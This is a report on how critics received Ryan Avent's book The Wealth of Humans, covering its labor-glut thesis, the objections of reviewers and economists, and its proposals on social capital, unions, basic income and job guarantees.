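# Reception and criticism of Ryan Avent's The Wealth of Humans

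## What the book argues and how reviewers judged it overall

*The Wealth of Humans* is a 2016 book about the future of work by Ryan Avent, then an editor and columnist at The Economist. Avent argues that automation, globalization and the rising output of a skilled few are creating more labor than the economy can employ at good wages, so societies that distribute most income through jobs will have to find another way to share it. The American and British editions both came out on 20 September 2016, according to NetGalley's advance-reader listing, *The Wealth of Humans* (2016), and its separate British page. St. Martin's Press subtitled the American edition *Work, Power, and Status in the Twenty-first Century*, while Allen Lane, a Penguin imprint, subtitled the British one *Work and Its Absence in the Twenty-first Century*. Donald Officer, a former public servant, thought the British subtitle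 summarized Avent's theme, though his review for The Innovation Journal, *The Wealth of Humans* (2017), spends more space on power and status than on joblessness.

Avent covered the global economy for The Economist for 15 years, according to *Ryan Avent*, a page by his literary agent, Jonathan Conway. Before that he worked as an economic consultant and an industry analyst at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Ryan Avent* (2018), a review of the Spanish translation in the journal Tendencias Sociales, adds that he specialized in economic history at the London School of Economics, which may explain how often he turns to the industrial revolution for guidance. He now works for Select Equity Group, an investment firm, and has written another book, *In Good Faith*, which he discussed in The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 581*.

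### The argument in outline

The book's title is a pun with three meanings, which Derek Thompson of The Atlantic suggested to Avent in an interview and Avent accepted. Climateer Investing's *A 'crisis of abundance' initially seems like a paradox* (2016) reposts part of the interview. The title echoes Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, refers to money and who will earn it, and uses "wealth" to mean a surplus, as in a wealth of humans with too little to do.

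Avent starts from the claim that technological progress is accelerating, as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee do in *The Second Machine Age*. Productivity, or output per hour worked, was growing slowly in 2016, and economists such as Robert Gordon took this as a sign that the era of fast growth was over. Avent told Thompson that he strongly disagreed. His main reason was machine intelligence, which firms can use almost anywhere, from driving to customer service, and which he saw improving very quickly. He expected it to matter about as much as steam and electricity had, and he repeated the comparison a year later in Social Europe's interview *The Wealth of Humans* (2017).

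Avent argues that three forces together produce an abundance of labor, or a labor glut, in which so many people are willing to work that wages and bargaining power stay low. Automation lets machines take over tasks that people did. Globalization brings workers in poorer countries into competition with workers in rich ones; Prospect's *Books in brief* gives Avent's figure as a billion additional workers in the coming decades. Technology also makes a small number of highly skilled people more productive, so a few can do work that once took many. Many people keep working, but for less pay. Prospect's reviewer pointed out that economists usually agree such a glut cannot happen, so this is the claim Avent most needs to persuade readers of.

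According to Robert VerBruggen's summary in The American Conservative, *Our Workless Future*, Avent argues that when output grows and wages do not, the gains go to bosses, financiers and the owners of land in thriving cities. In Avent's account, a modern company's most valuable asset is the know-how its people share, which he calls social capital, and those at the top of firms and those who own property nearby are best placed to collect the returns. Economists track part of this shift through the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. In Fortune's *60-Second Book Review*, Anne VanderMey (2016) chose one fact for readers to remember, that labor's share had been shrinking since 1990.

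The last step of Avent's argument concerns society more than economics. Jobs give people purchasing power, order their days and tie them to others, as he wrote in an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. If the labor market can no longer do this for large numbers of people, governments must either shore up work or replace it, and Avent expects a long and bitter political fight over which. In his view, the familiar remedies will no longer work as they once did, and the summary on Penguin's *The Wealth of Humans* page lists better education, wage subsidies (public money that tops up low pay) and new industries among them. The precedent is the industrial revolution, after which, as VanderMey relayed it, stability returned only with a world war and the invention of welfare. Avent closes the book by asking readers to be generous and not to be frightened.

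### Endorsements

*The Wealth of Humans*, 2 Seas Agency's sales page for translation rights, quotes five well-known economists and economics writers who praised Avent for the publishers. Most of the quotations are about the author. Thomas Piketty, the French economist who wrote *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, admired Avent's gift for explaining economic ideas and predicted that the book would be very successful. Tim Harford, who wrote *The Undercover Economist*, called Avent one of the sharpest writers in the field. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University said that many of the world's top economists read Avent and debate with him, but did not judge the book's argument.

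Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, said more about the book's content. He wrote that the forces Avent analyzes will shape the world long after the quarrels of 2016, and called the book "a great starting point" for understanding them. Only Brynjolfsson endorsed the central premise, writing that many workers now find their labor superfluous. He was not neutral, since Avent takes his side against Gordon.

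VerBruggen listed the earlier books that Avent names and promises to reconcile with one another, including Piketty's *Capital*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Race Against the Machine* and Cowen's *Average Is Over*. Three of the five endorsers had therefore written books that Avent was proposing to reconcile. Their praise is good evidence that leading figures in the debate took Avent seriously, but they left it to the reviewers to judge whether he had succeeded.

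### The reviews

Newspapers and magazines in Britain and the United States gave the book wide and mostly warm coverage. For many of these reviews, this report relies on extracts from publishers' and agents' pages, which leave out criticism. 2 Seas Agency quotes the last sentence of the Prospect review, which calls the argument important, but omits the review's comment that Avent is "perhaps weakest" on the mechanics of political change. The agency also quotes Giles Wilkes's praise in The Economist at length but omits his remark, included on Jonathan Conway's page, that the virtuosity with which Avent knocked down possible solutions was "disquieting". The praise in the extracts is real, but it does not show that the reviewers had no objections.

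| Reviewer | Outlet | Date | Overall verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Pearlstein | Washington Post | October 2016 | Ambitious and accessible; asks the right questions | Extract |
| Emma Jacobs | Financial Times | 22 September 2016 | Timely and clear; thin on daily life | Extract, and Officer's account |
| Daniel Susskind | Sunday Times | Not given | Compelling, troubling and plausible | Extract |
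| Giles Wilkes | The Economist (Avent's employer) | Not given | Full of counterintuitive insights; disquieting on solutions | Extract |
| Martin Vander Weyer | Daily Telegraph | Not given | Vivid; bears comparison with Piketty | Extract |
| Christopher Caldwell | Literary Review | Not given | Intelligent, honest and clear | Extract |
| Peter Thal Larsen | Reuters Breakingviews | Not given | Wide-ranging and highly readable | Extract |
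| Duncan Weldon | Prospect | Not given | Important; weak on how politics changes | Full review |
| Anne VanderMey | Fortune | 28 September 2016 | Compelling | Full review |
| Robert VerBruggen | The American Conservative | Late September 2016 | Welcome, but scattered and repetitive | Full review |

Almost everyone liked the writing, but reviewers disagreed more sharply about the book's range. Wood (2016) announced Pearlstein's review for George Mason University in *Professor Steven Pearlstein reviews "The Wealth of Humans"*. Pearlstein admired how Avent moves between branches of economics that are seldom connected: labor economics and finance, trade and the organization of industries, economic history and economic geography. Vander Weyer thought Avent worked complex ideas into vivid models, as if out of Plasticine, and put the book alongside Piketty's. Wilkes enjoyed the book's surprises,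 most of all Avent's suggestion that a person who wants a secure living might make something like artisanal cheese, where low productivity is a selling point.

VerBruggen saw the same breadth as a fault. On page 16, Avent compares earlier writers to blind men who each describe one part of an elephant, and says that his own book will reconcile their accounts. VerBruggen thought this a big promise for a book whose endnotes begin before page 250, and he found the result often scattered rather than comprehensive. He added that Avent repeats himself and spends many pages on side issues, especially company culture. He suggested that readers might do better with *A world without work is coming* (Avent, 2016), the 1,500-word version that Avent had just published in the Guardian. Even so, he called the book a welcome addition with fascinating insights throughout.

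VerBruggen's complaint is only partly fair. A short book that sets out to supersede Piketty, Cowen and Brynjolfsson together invites the charge of overreach. But company culture is central to Avent's argument. It is his main example of social capital, which he uses to explain why owners and managers collect the gains, and VerBruggen's own summary of the argument relies on it. VerBruggen does show that Avent discusses company culture at too great a length. That is a fault of exposition, and a 1,500-word article could fix it only by leaving out much of the reasoning.

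According to Officer, Jacobs's review found Avent strong on high-level analysis but weak on illustrations of daily life, whether on the poorer streets of big cities or in anxious households that are falling behind. Penguin's description of his research makes her criticism plausible, since the sources it mentions are firms, experts and investors, including Volvo's operations in Sweden, Chinese factories, Indian development economists and Silicon Valley venture capitalists. Officer thought it fairer to treat the book as extended investigative journalism, a report on how things stand and why they persist. That defense does not fully answer Jacobs, because Avent makes claims about what work means to the people who do it and how they will react politically when it fails them. Workers' testimony would have provided evidence on those claims as well as illustration.

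Reviewers also disagreed about what Avent predicts. VanderMey wrote in Fortune that the book forecasts mass displacement of employees, "both inevitable and imminent". Susskind contrasted it with the popular picture of people arriving at work one day to find a robot in their chair. He praised Avent for a more plausible account, in which work slowly and persistently loses importance while people argue over a new political settlement. Both readings have some basis, because Avent writes about two time spans. In the far future he imagines machines that do nearly everything, and the Guardian ran his article under the line that robots will eventually do all our jobs. For the coming decades he expects workers to have less bargaining power and poor wages. When Thompson asked for his best evidence, he pointed to weak wage growth at a time of low unemployment. Susskind's reading is the better guide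 to this nearer period, which takes up most of the argument. The publishers' summary adds to the confusion by leading with the figure that 47% of American employment is at risk of automation within two or three decades.

Several reviewers found the book both hopeful and grim. Thal Larsen called it optimistic about innovation and gloomy about the consequences, and Prospect's reviewer said much the same. The Earthbound Report's *The Wealth of Humans, by Ryan Avent* (2016), a review on a blog about social justice and the environment, called the book thoughtful and original. Its author saw in it a choice between a more equal, more fulfilling future and one of extreme politics in which the developing world is left behind again. The Weekly Sift's *Social Capital and Inequality* (2017) attributed the book's balance to Avent's being an economic journalist, who cataloged forces and possibilities,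 whereas technologists and futurists tend to assemble evidence for a single prediction. The blog's author found the book more interesting on present inequality than on the future.

Four reviewers with little else in common criticized the book's ending. Wilkes was uneasy at how thoroughly Avent ruled out solutions, Prospect's reviewer wanted more on how political change comes about, and Officer wrote that a book like this "cries out for fresh, dynamic ideas". The bluntest criticism came from Work's New Age (2016), the blog of a writer with a competing book on the same subject, who called the conclusions vague and could not tell what Avent meant by asking people to be generous. The blogger also said he had seen no mention of a guaranteed basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but VerBruggen did find it in the book, along with infrastructure projects and printing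 money. That mistake does not undermine the broader complaint, which the other three reviewers shared in some form.

On 9 October 2016, the economist and blogger Brad DeLong excerpted Avent's essay *Welcome to a World without Work*, which sets out the book's main ideas, in Equitable Growth's series of recommended reading. He added a comment about two ways to measure what a worker contributes. Average product is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal product is the output that would disappear if one worker left. If a firm of 100 people produces $20 million of goods a year and would still produce $19.95 million with 99, its average product is $200,000 a head and its marginal product is $50,000. DeLong claimed that almost everybody now has a marginal product vastly below the average, including most of the highly paid, whose places somebody else could fill with only a small loss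 of output.

DeLong's comment supports Avent more than any of the jacket quotations do. If most of what an economy produces comes from accumulated knowledge and institutions, and little from any one person's effort, then high pay is weak evidence of a high contribution, and who should get the surplus is open to political debate. But DeLong was commenting on the essay, and did not say whether Avent made his case in the book.

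Ordinary readers raised the most substantial objection. Fox (2017), in a detailed summary of the book also titled *The Wealth of Humans*, reports that the main criticism among Amazon's reviewers, some of them very well informed, was that Avent overstates how far technology makes inequality inevitable. They thought he gives too little weight to political and institutional decisions, such as infrastructure spending that raises the local demand for labor, or social conventions that boost wages. Avent does expect politics to settle how the gains are shared in future, but the critics question whether past political choices had already done much to cause the weak wages he attributes to a glut of workers.

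## The labor glut: the reasoning and the objections to it

Avent argues that workers who lose their jobs to machines still have bills to pay, so they compete for other jobs with many people of similar, modest skills. He set out the reasoning most fully in a 2017 essay, "The Productivity Paradox", which the website Evonomics reposted as *How Low-Paying Jobs and Weak Safety Nets Reduce Innovation and Productivity*. He asks readers to imagine a robot, unveiled tomorrow, that could do the work of 30% of the workforce. Employment would not fall by 30%, because most of the people it replaced could not afford to stop working. They would apply for other jobs, and wages would fall until some gave up and lived off their families, or until people became cheap enough to hire for barely useful work, such as being the fifth landscaper on a tech magnate's household staff. Workers abroad, newly connected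 to rich-country employers by global supply chains, add to the competition.

Low wages then give firms less reason to invest in automation. For example, a machine that costs $30,000 a year and replaces one worker saves the firm $5,000 a year if the worker earns $35,000. If a glut of applicants has pushed the wage down to $25,000, the machine would lose the firm $5,000 a year, so the firm keeps the worker until the machine costs less than $25,000. Avent told Kingsley (2016), in *Too many people, not enough jobs*, that Amazon had invested in warehouse robots, but that it made no economic sense to automate every job while people queued to work for $11 or $12 an hour. Full-time work at $12 an hour pays about $25,000 a year.

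Buying the machine is only part of the cost of automating. Avent points out that computing power is cheap but working out how to reorganize a business around it is expensive, and firms with cheap workers feel little pressure to try. He compares this with James Watt's steam engine, which spread first where labor was expensive and energy cheap, and reached other places only after engineers had improved it and firms had learned how to make money from it. Cheap labor therefore delays automation both by discouraging firms from adopting a technology and by leaving fewer firms to improve it.

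### Why productivity could stay low

Avent was trying to explain why output per hour was barely growing. If machines were replacing workers, it should have been soaring. Duncan Weldon, who had reviewed the book, argued in a separate article for Prospect that a real robot revolution would bring surging investment and productivity. He wrote that the real worry was that robots "aren't taking our jobs fast enough".

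Avent replied that fast technological progress and slow productivity growth can go together. Firms with cheap workers put off automating, which holds back productivity in their own industries. Displaced workers also move into jobs where an hour's work produces little, which pulls down the average. As a hypothetical example of the second effect, suppose 100 workers each produce $50,000 a year, and machines replace 30 of them without changing total output. Output per remaining worker rises by 43%. If the 30 displaced workers find jobs in which they produce $15,000 each, output per worker across all 100 rises by only 9%. Turner, in *Capitalism in the Age of Robots*, likewise sees no paradox, because very rapid technological growth is bound to multiply low-productivity jobs.

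Productivity still rises in that example, and the economist Noah Smith based his reply to Avent on this point. His blog post *Robuts takin' jerbs* (Noahpinion, 2017) describes Paul Krugman's model of part of Avent's argument. In the model, the economy produces one good using two techniques. Technique A uses more machines and fewer people than technique B, and only technique A improves.

The model is easier to follow with numbers, again invented. An economy has 100 machines and 100 workers. Making one unit takes four machines and one worker with technique A, or one machine and four workers with technique B. Let *r* be what a machine earns and *w* what a worker earns, both in units of output. Competition leaves each technique just covering its costs:

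- Technique A: 4*r* + *w* = 1
- Technique B: *r* + 4*w* = 1

Both *r* and *w* equal 0.20. The economy makes 40 units, and 80 of the 100 workers use technique B. Now suppose technique A improves and needs only half a worker per unit, so its equation becomes 4*r* + 0.5*w* = 1. Firms using A bid up the price of machines, which leaves firms using B with less to pay in wages. The wage falls to about 0.19, the number of workers using technique B rises to about 90, and total output rises to about 42 units.

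Wages fall and workers crowd into labor-intensive jobs, just as Avent describes. But output per worker rises by about 5%, and it would rise faster if technique A improved faster. Smith concluded that better robots cannot by themselves slow productivity growth across a whole economy. Technique B would also have to stop improving, which would leave "a world where robots are the only thing still rising".

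Smith also thought that the effect in Avent's investment argument is self-limiting, because if low wages stop firms from buying robots, robots displace fewer workers. The relief for workers might be small, though. With the $30,000 machine, wages can recover only to $30,000, because above that firms would again save money by buying the machine. That limit falls as machines get cheaper.

Smith's criticism weakens Avent's explanation of the productivity slowdown, which needs another cause. Avent offered several. He told Kingsley that statistics miss some of the gains and that firms take decades to learn how to use a major invention, as they did with electricity. In the essay he added weak demand, because a falling labor share moves income to people who save more of it. These may all be true, but a skeptic like Weldon could accept most of them without believing in a labor glut.

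Two commenters on Smith's post gave anecdotal support for the investment argument. A supply-chain executive wrote that half of his projects had raised productivity through automation and better processes, while the other half had moved work to cheaper labor, which lowered output per hour but saved enough in wages to more than make up for it. Another commenter described a Chinese supplier who laughed at the idea of buying a $35,000 precision die, because the extra machining it would save cost him only five cents a part. At that price, the die would have paid for itself only after 700,000 parts.

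Avent's interviewer at Social Europe objected that machines can eventually undercut even the cheapest workers. He cited Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, which had replaced about 20,000 low-paid Chinese workers with robots that ran around the clock and repaid their cost within a year. Avent largely agreed, calling it "a race to the bottom that humans are bound to lose", and expected the pressure on labor markets to grow. His explanation of slow productivity, that cheap labor holds back automation, therefore applies only while people cost less than machines. After that, investment and productivity should rise quickly, as Weldon said they would in a real robot revolution.

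### Low pay rather than mass unemployment

In the same interview, Avent said that the biggest effect of the digital revolution "is not going to be mass unemployment". He expected people to find work, but at very low pay. He also expected less automation than the most dire forecasts implied, because jobs change as machines take over parts of them. An employee whose computer work is partly automated may spend more time on other tasks.

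This differs from the forecast of imminent mass displacement that VanderMey reported in Fortune. Avent does expect displacement, but he argues that most displaced workers go back to work. He told Kingsley in an interview published five days before the Fortune review that the economy resolves a labor glut by forcing workers to accept low pay, so he did not retreat to this milder view after the reviews came out.

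They do so because leaving the labor force means poverty where benefits are meager, so automation increases poverty and inequality more than unemployment. Avent told Kingsley that keeping people in the labor force to become "the third Walmart greeter" already felt a little like make-work. In a country with generous benefits, the same technology could raise unemployment, so a low unemployment rate alone is weak evidence that there is no glut.

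Workers can also lose out while keeping their jobs. In his later newsletter *Ok Computer*, Avent imagines that firms can suddenly buy trucks that drive themselves on any route. Few firms would scrap working trucks at once, since the new ones would be expensive and waiting would let others find the faults. But drivers would immediately lose bargaining power. Pay and conditions would get worse, the drivers with the best alternatives would leave, and productivity might fall for a while. Avent describes such technology as a reservoir of "quasi-labor" that firms can draw on when it suits them.

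The truck example supports Susskind's view, quoted by 2 Seas Agency, that a slow decline of work is more plausible than sudden replacement by robots. The gradual account includes a cause, a sequence and a reason for delay, all of which the sudden one lacks. But the gradual account is also harder to test, because for years a labor market full of drivers whose jobs were threatened might look much like one in which employers had strong bargaining power for other reasons.

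### The employment trilemma

New industries have absorbed displaced workers before, but Avent expects the next ones to do it badly. His reason is the employment trilemma, the claim that new kinds of work can have at most two of three features: high productivity and pay, resistance to automation, and room for many workers. Fox explains how this applies to several jobs.

Machines cannot easily do solar installers' work, and cheap panels have created a market large enough to employ many of them. But once panels are cheap, installation makes up most of what a customer pays, which limits how far installers' wages can rise. Care work is similar. As technology takes over other parts of medicine, the remaining jobs require a good bedside manner and a willingness to do basic, often unpleasant tasks. These jobs pay poorly because many people can do them. Making artisanal cheese can provide a good living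 that no machine threatens, but only a few customers can afford the product. Henry Ford's factories paid well and employed huge numbers of people, but dividing the work into simple steps made it easier to automate.

Wilkes's favorite surprise in the book, that low productivity can protect a job, depends on whether productivity means the amount produced per hour or its value. An artisan makes little cheese in an hour, but customers pay enough for it to make that hour's work valuable. A machine that made the same cheese faster would destroy part of what they were paying for.

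Avent's cases make the trilemma plausible but do not show that it holds everywhere. He told Social Europe that a truck driver who loses his job might become a plumber or an electrician, and that these trades pay well in thriving cities such as London and Frankfurt. Both trades are hard to automate. The main obstacle he named was that residents of such cities do not want enough housing built for newcomers. In that case, local politics limits the number of good jobs at least as much as technology does.

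### The lump-of-labor objection

Weldon noted in Prospect that some economists rule out a labor glut. They regard the idea as an example of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. When machines make goods cheaper, customers have money left over for other things, and producing those things creates jobs. An essay from the Hoover Institution gives two examples. Farming lost most of its jobs while total employment kept pace with the labor force, and the number of employed men rose after 1950 even as large numbers of women took jobs.

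Avent does not commit the fallacy. When Kingsley raised the objection, Avent replied that he saw no contradiction, because falling wages are one way a market finds work for everyone. The Hoover examples address the number of jobs, but his argument is about what jobs pay. The British subtitle and the Guardian article did make that argument easy to misunderstand.

A harder question for Avent is whether wages would stay low. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) recount that after farms mechanized, new industries needed people for new tasks, such as clerical work, and wages grew. They add that such offsetting changes have been weaker over the past three decades. Avent told Kingsley that earlier generations also had help from universal schooling and affordable college, which prepared people for better jobs.

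Economic theory does not settle the matter. Autor and Salomons's *Robocalypse Now* reports that the standard answer to whether productivity growth harms employment is no, but that the answer in much recent theory is "maybe". Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2019) showed that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's pay, and that it will raise the average wage if machines and other investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. Pay could still fall for less skilled workers, whom Avent worries about most. Berg, Buffie and Zanna's *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018) treated robots as a distinct kind of capital that replaces people more readily, and assumed that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In its main model, real wages fall at first and may take generations to recover.

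In the two-technique economy, a long slump can end in recovery. Suppose investors respond to the higher return on machines by building more of them. Workers gradually move from technique B to technique A, but the wage stays at 0.19 as long as anyone still uses B. The last worker leaves B when the number of machines has grown from 100 to 800, which would take about 43 years at 5% a year. If machines then earn what they did at the start, the wage jumps to 0.40, twice its original level. The example is far too simple to use as a forecast, but it does not assume a fixed amount of work, and everyone has a job throughout.

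A glut that lasts for most of a working life is therefore possible in theory. The idea is older than the digital revolution. Krugman wrote in June 2026 that the classical economist David Ricardo came to believe machinery could hurt workers, and that strongly "capital-biased" technology can lower wages while GDP grows.

### Technology or policy

Avent's critics had a better case when they questioned how much technology is to blame. In his Guardian article, which subjectivenewsreader (2016) excerpts, Avent calls technology "the primary culprit" behind weak wages, rising inequality and the shift of income toward profits. According to Fox, he accepts that policy has tilted toward the wealthy but considers the underlying problem structural. Well-informed Amazon reviewers disputed that technology is the main cause, and several economists have made much the same objection to other explanations that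 blame robots.

Krugman did so in a column that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette ran as *Don't blame robots* (2019). Technology has always displaced some workers, he wrote, but until the 1970s rising productivity also raised most people's wages. He blamed the change on workers' loss of bargaining power, which he traced to political decisions, beginning with the federal minimum wage. *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018), a Roosevelt Institute report, agrees that the link between productivity and pay has broken. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with low- and middle-income workers, said the attention to robots was a distraction from policies that had shifted power away from those workers. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) likewise says it is wrong or exaggerated to treat automation as the main cause of inequality and stagnant wages.

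The economist Douglas Campbell answered Avent's essay in March 2017, in a post that LAJ republished as *Robots and Inequality*. "Are Reagan-Thatcher countries the only ones with robots?" he asked. Japan and Germany had plenty of robots and roughly the same technology as the United States, but inequality had not risen as much there since 1980. Campbell attributed the difference to changes in labor-market institutions and top tax rates. He blamed slow wage growth on a weak job market and the Federal Reserve, which had raised interest rates while inflation was below its target.

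Campbell's comparison is a serious problem for the claim that technology is the primary cause, since a cause common to all these countries cannot explain why their results differ. It is less of a problem for the glut mechanism itself, because much of Campbell's evidence concerns the share of income going to the top 1%, while Avent's mechanism concerns the pay of ordinary workers. The mechanism also already depends on institutions, because thin safety nets force displaced people to accept low wages. Krugman's dates are another difficulty for Avent, because if pay diverged from productivity in the 1970s, it did so before most of the digital technology and global supply chains that Avent blames.

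Avent's best reply is that technology and bargaining power are hard to separate. Unions once raised pay by threatening to leave an employer with no workers. According to VerBruggen's account of the book in The American Conservative, that threat loses its force when the employer can automate instead. The truck drivers lose bargaining power in the same way, even before any driverless trucks are on the road. So even if weak bargaining power explains low pay, economists would still have to ask what weakened it.

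In *Ok Computer*, Avent also disputed the claim that technology has always worked out well for workers. He wrote that the Luddites were right that machines would destroy their livelihoods, and that living standards grew slowly and fitfully during the first century of industrialization. Workers shared in the gains only after they won the vote and the right to organize, and after governments built schools and safety nets. He concluded that technology is often very bad for workers unless society responds forcefully. This is close to his critics' position on policy. He conceded more in the same newsletter, where he regretted how reluctantly the book had turned to organized labor.

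## Social capital, status and the proposed remedies

Avent's second argument is that the people who work in a company or live in a country create its social capital together, but the owners of financial capital collect most of the return.

The Weekly Sift quotes the book's definition of social capital as individual knowledge that "only has value in particular social contexts". Respect for property rights is worth little to someone whose neighbors do not share it, and knowing how a productive firm does things is useful only inside that firm. Human capital, such as a welder's skill, goes wherever the welder goes. Avent uses "social capital" to mean a literal factor of production, like land or machinery, while the sociologist's version of the term, familiar from Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, is closer to a metaphor.

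In the essay that DeLong excerpted for Equitable Growth, Avent wrote that more than 80% of the value of the companies in the S&P 500 was "dark matter". Physical assets and the wage bill made up less than 20%, the reverse of the 1970s. He attributed much of the dark matter to know-how, meaning a firm's culture, incentives and unwritten knowledge. But the 80% is everything left after subtracting physical assets and wages, so it also includes what investors pay for market dominance. Avent told Bedell (2017), in *After work*, an interview for the think tank Centre for London, that some technology companies look a little like natural monopolies. Some of the dark matter may therefore be monopoly profit, which a firm can earn without an especially good culture.

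### Why workers do not collect the return

A worker who quits cannot use the old firm's culture at a new one, so threatening to leave gives them little leverage. Fox adds that a chief executive has more leverage because they are harder and costlier to replace. Avent used himself as an example in a book extract that Evonomics published as *You Might Have Earned It, But Don't Forget That Your Wealth Came from Society*. He could threaten to leave The Economist, but many people with similar skills could learn its culture and do his job. He worked long hours mainly to keep one of a limited number of posts.

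In the earlier example of a firm whose 100 people produce $20 million a year, one worker who threatens to quit puts only $50,000 of output at risk. If all 100 threatened to quit together, the whole $20 million would be at risk. Their shared knowledge is very valuable, but it gives each worker almost no bargaining power.

Avent applies the same reasoning to the rich. In the extract, he finds it easier to imagine someone else making Bill Gates's fortune in modern America than Gates making it in 18th-century France, which had no community of engineers to draw on. The Weekly Sift added that if a company broke up, the stockholders would sell the buildings and patents and the employees would leave with their skills, but the social capital would vanish. Nobody therefore has an obvious claim to own it, though stockholders collect most of its value while the company lasts.

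The Irish economist Stephen Kinsella, in *Review of 'The Wealth of Humans'*, thought Avent stretched the concept of social capital too far. He read Avent as arguing that people will adapt to artificial intelligence because machines cannot replace their social capital. Kinsella saw social capital as what people fall back on when they have little else: poor people build close-knit communities because they must, and small firms build good cultures to survive. They cannot lend it, sell it or give it away, and when a member leaves or dies, some of the trust and information is lost. Kinsella doubted that social capital alone could save comfortable Westerners from the effects of AI.

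The objection weakens the hopeful reading of the book but supports Avent's account of who gains. Workers cannot sell their part in a firm's culture, while shareholders can because the share price includes the culture's value. Kinsella's point is harder to reconcile with Avent's views on immigration, which rest on the assumption that newcomers can share in a society's social capital and add to it.

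Jonathan Malesic, reviewing the book for the Catholic magazine America, used social capital to argue that generous redistribution of income should include people who do not work. He reasoned that American companies profit from the rule of law, respect for innovation and even the stigma attached to unemployment, and that everyone who upholds these customs helps to create the wealth, including people without jobs. He thought Avent had arrived, presumably by accident, at something like Catholic teaching on solidarity.

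Malesic's example of the stigma of unemployment works against him, because if that stigma makes the economy more productive, paying people who do not work may weaken it and leave less to share. His argument also doesn't extend to people abroad, since someone in a Dhaka slum does little to maintain American customs. Avent includes them by appealing to luck. Nobody earns the society they are born into, so a child in Dhaka is as much an heir to humanity's accumulated knowledge as a child in Palo Alto. Neither argument establishes how large anyone's share should be.

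### Work as a source of standing

Redistribution could replace a wage, but Avent told Social Europe that jobs also give people identity and a sense of agency. He said they act as a "social currency" too, showing that a person contributes and so may take part in society. *The Wealth of Humans - A Review*, published on the Christian blog Ethics and Culture, praised this account and said it set Avent apart from writers who treat a basic income as a complete solution.

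VerBruggen made the same theme central to his review in The American Conservative. He wrote that people without work often suffer psychologically even when they have enough money, and that they volunteer less, attend church less and spend more time on mindless leisure. He cited Nicholas Eberstadt's research on American men outside the labor force. He also noted Avent's observation that populist voters seem to want good jobs rather than handouts. If so, a government that sent them money could still lose their votes. VerBruggen added that at some point it would no longer be realistic to offer everyone a good job.

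Bedell asked Avent whether people could live well without work, given the addiction and suicide among those who have none. Avent replied that these people had grown up with one idea of what makes a person valuable and could hardly replace it within a generation. It is unclear how much of the harm comes from lacking a job and how much from lacking one in a society that expects people to work. Avent suggested looking at healthy retirees, who take courses and start small businesses, but they are an imperfect guide because most of them feel they have earned their pensions. Kingsley raised the example of young men who play video games all day and seem content. Avent answered that most people think such a life is bad, but that in his ideal future people would decide for themselves what to enjoy.

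### Education and unions

Avent does not expect more schooling to rescue workers in rich countries. About 90% of young people in these countries finish high school and fewer than half finish college, according to VerBruggen's summary, and Avent writes that many of those who do not finish "lack the cognitive ability to do so". VerBruggen compared this claim to the views of Charles Murray, the conservative social scientist, and did not dispute it. Work's New Age agreed that the easy gains from schooling are gone and said Avent had put it better. In *The Innovation Journal*, Officer described a glut of qualifications, with employers asking more of applicants for entry-level jobs and paying them less.

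Reviewers should have challenged the claim about ability more than they did. In Fox's summary, the necessary education is now beyond most people's economic reach but only "possibly" beyond their intellectual reach, and governments can help with the cost. The case against relying on education also does not depend on the claim. If more people qualify for the best jobs than there are openings, those left out compete for work one level down and lower the pay there.

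The example of the 100 workers looks like an argument for unions, since workers can threaten to withdraw their shared knowledge only as a group. VerBruggen reported that, according to the book, automation weakens that threat. He added that Uber's drivers may unionize, but the cabs will eventually drive themselves. Avent was more favorable to unions in his interviews, though he told Social Europe that they can win power for members by shutting other workers out. He told Bedell that something like the labor movement would have to return before the digital revolution could work for most people. German unions had bargained to share work as well as profits, and he could imagine a whole society working shorter weeks for higher hourly pay. But he thought the old model would succeed only where unions cover most of the workforce, as in the Nordic countries. He was no keener on a higher minimum wage.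 According to a 2016 review on the blog Interweave Consulting, he predicts in the book that it would eliminate jobs and speed up automation.

### Basic income or guaranteed jobs

Work's New Age overlooked Avent's treatment of a basic income, and five other reviewers disagree about his verdict. Fox says Avent thinks some income not tied to work is necessary in the end. Interweave Consulting says he thinks something like a basic income will probably be the answer, despite the difficult politics and economics. The Earthbound Report finds "a qualified nod", and VerBruggen says Avent lists it among measures with potential. Ethics and Culture reads Avent as saying that a basic income is unlikely to succeed in the long term.

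In interviews, Avent came closer to Fox's reading. He told both Kingsley and Bedell that a basic income was the logical end point, but a distant one. Existing welfare states work as insurance, which people pay into while they work and draw on when they are old or in trouble. A basic income would cut that link, and Avent imagined 30% to 40% of the population paying heavily to support people who mostly did not work. Before accepting that, voters would have to change their minds about who deserves help.

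Cost is another obstacle. If everyone received a fifth of average income, the payments would equal a fifth of national income before the government recovered any of it in tax. Avent warned Social Europe that a generous basic income would need taxes high enough to drive mobile capital abroad. He also thought its Silicon Valley enthusiasts were naive to treat it as a quick fix that would let them carry on with disruption.

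In the Social Europe interview, published in August 2017, Avent admitted that he threw up his hands a little in the book, and said of redistribution, "I don't have the answer". He expected that for the next few decades governments would combine wage subsidies with a job guarantee, a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it. A basic income provides purchasing power but leaves people without the structure and standing of a job, and he did not believe society would accept that for some time.

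A job guarantee also fits Avent's diagnosis better than a basic income does in a way he did not mention. If the government offered displaced workers a job at a decent wage, private employers would have to match it, and cheap labor would no longer be a reason to put off automating. But if people gain respect by contributing, a job that everyone knows the government invented for them may not earn them much respect. Avent's interviewer at Social Europe, who favored the guarantee, argued that there is plenty of worthwhile work in elder care, the arts and local communities, and that communities could choose what to pay for.

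Avent's position on wage subsidies seems to have shifted. The London School of Economics, announcing his talk there in September 2016, listed them with education and basic income among the remedies that no longer worked as they once had. Eleven months later, when Social Europe asked for his top priorities as a policymaker, he listed increasing wage subsidies first. He may have meant that they would delay the problem, since he said of his whole list that kicking the can down the road might not be so bad. But subsidies don't reduce the supply of willing workers, and employers who can fill jobs easily may respond by offering lower pay.

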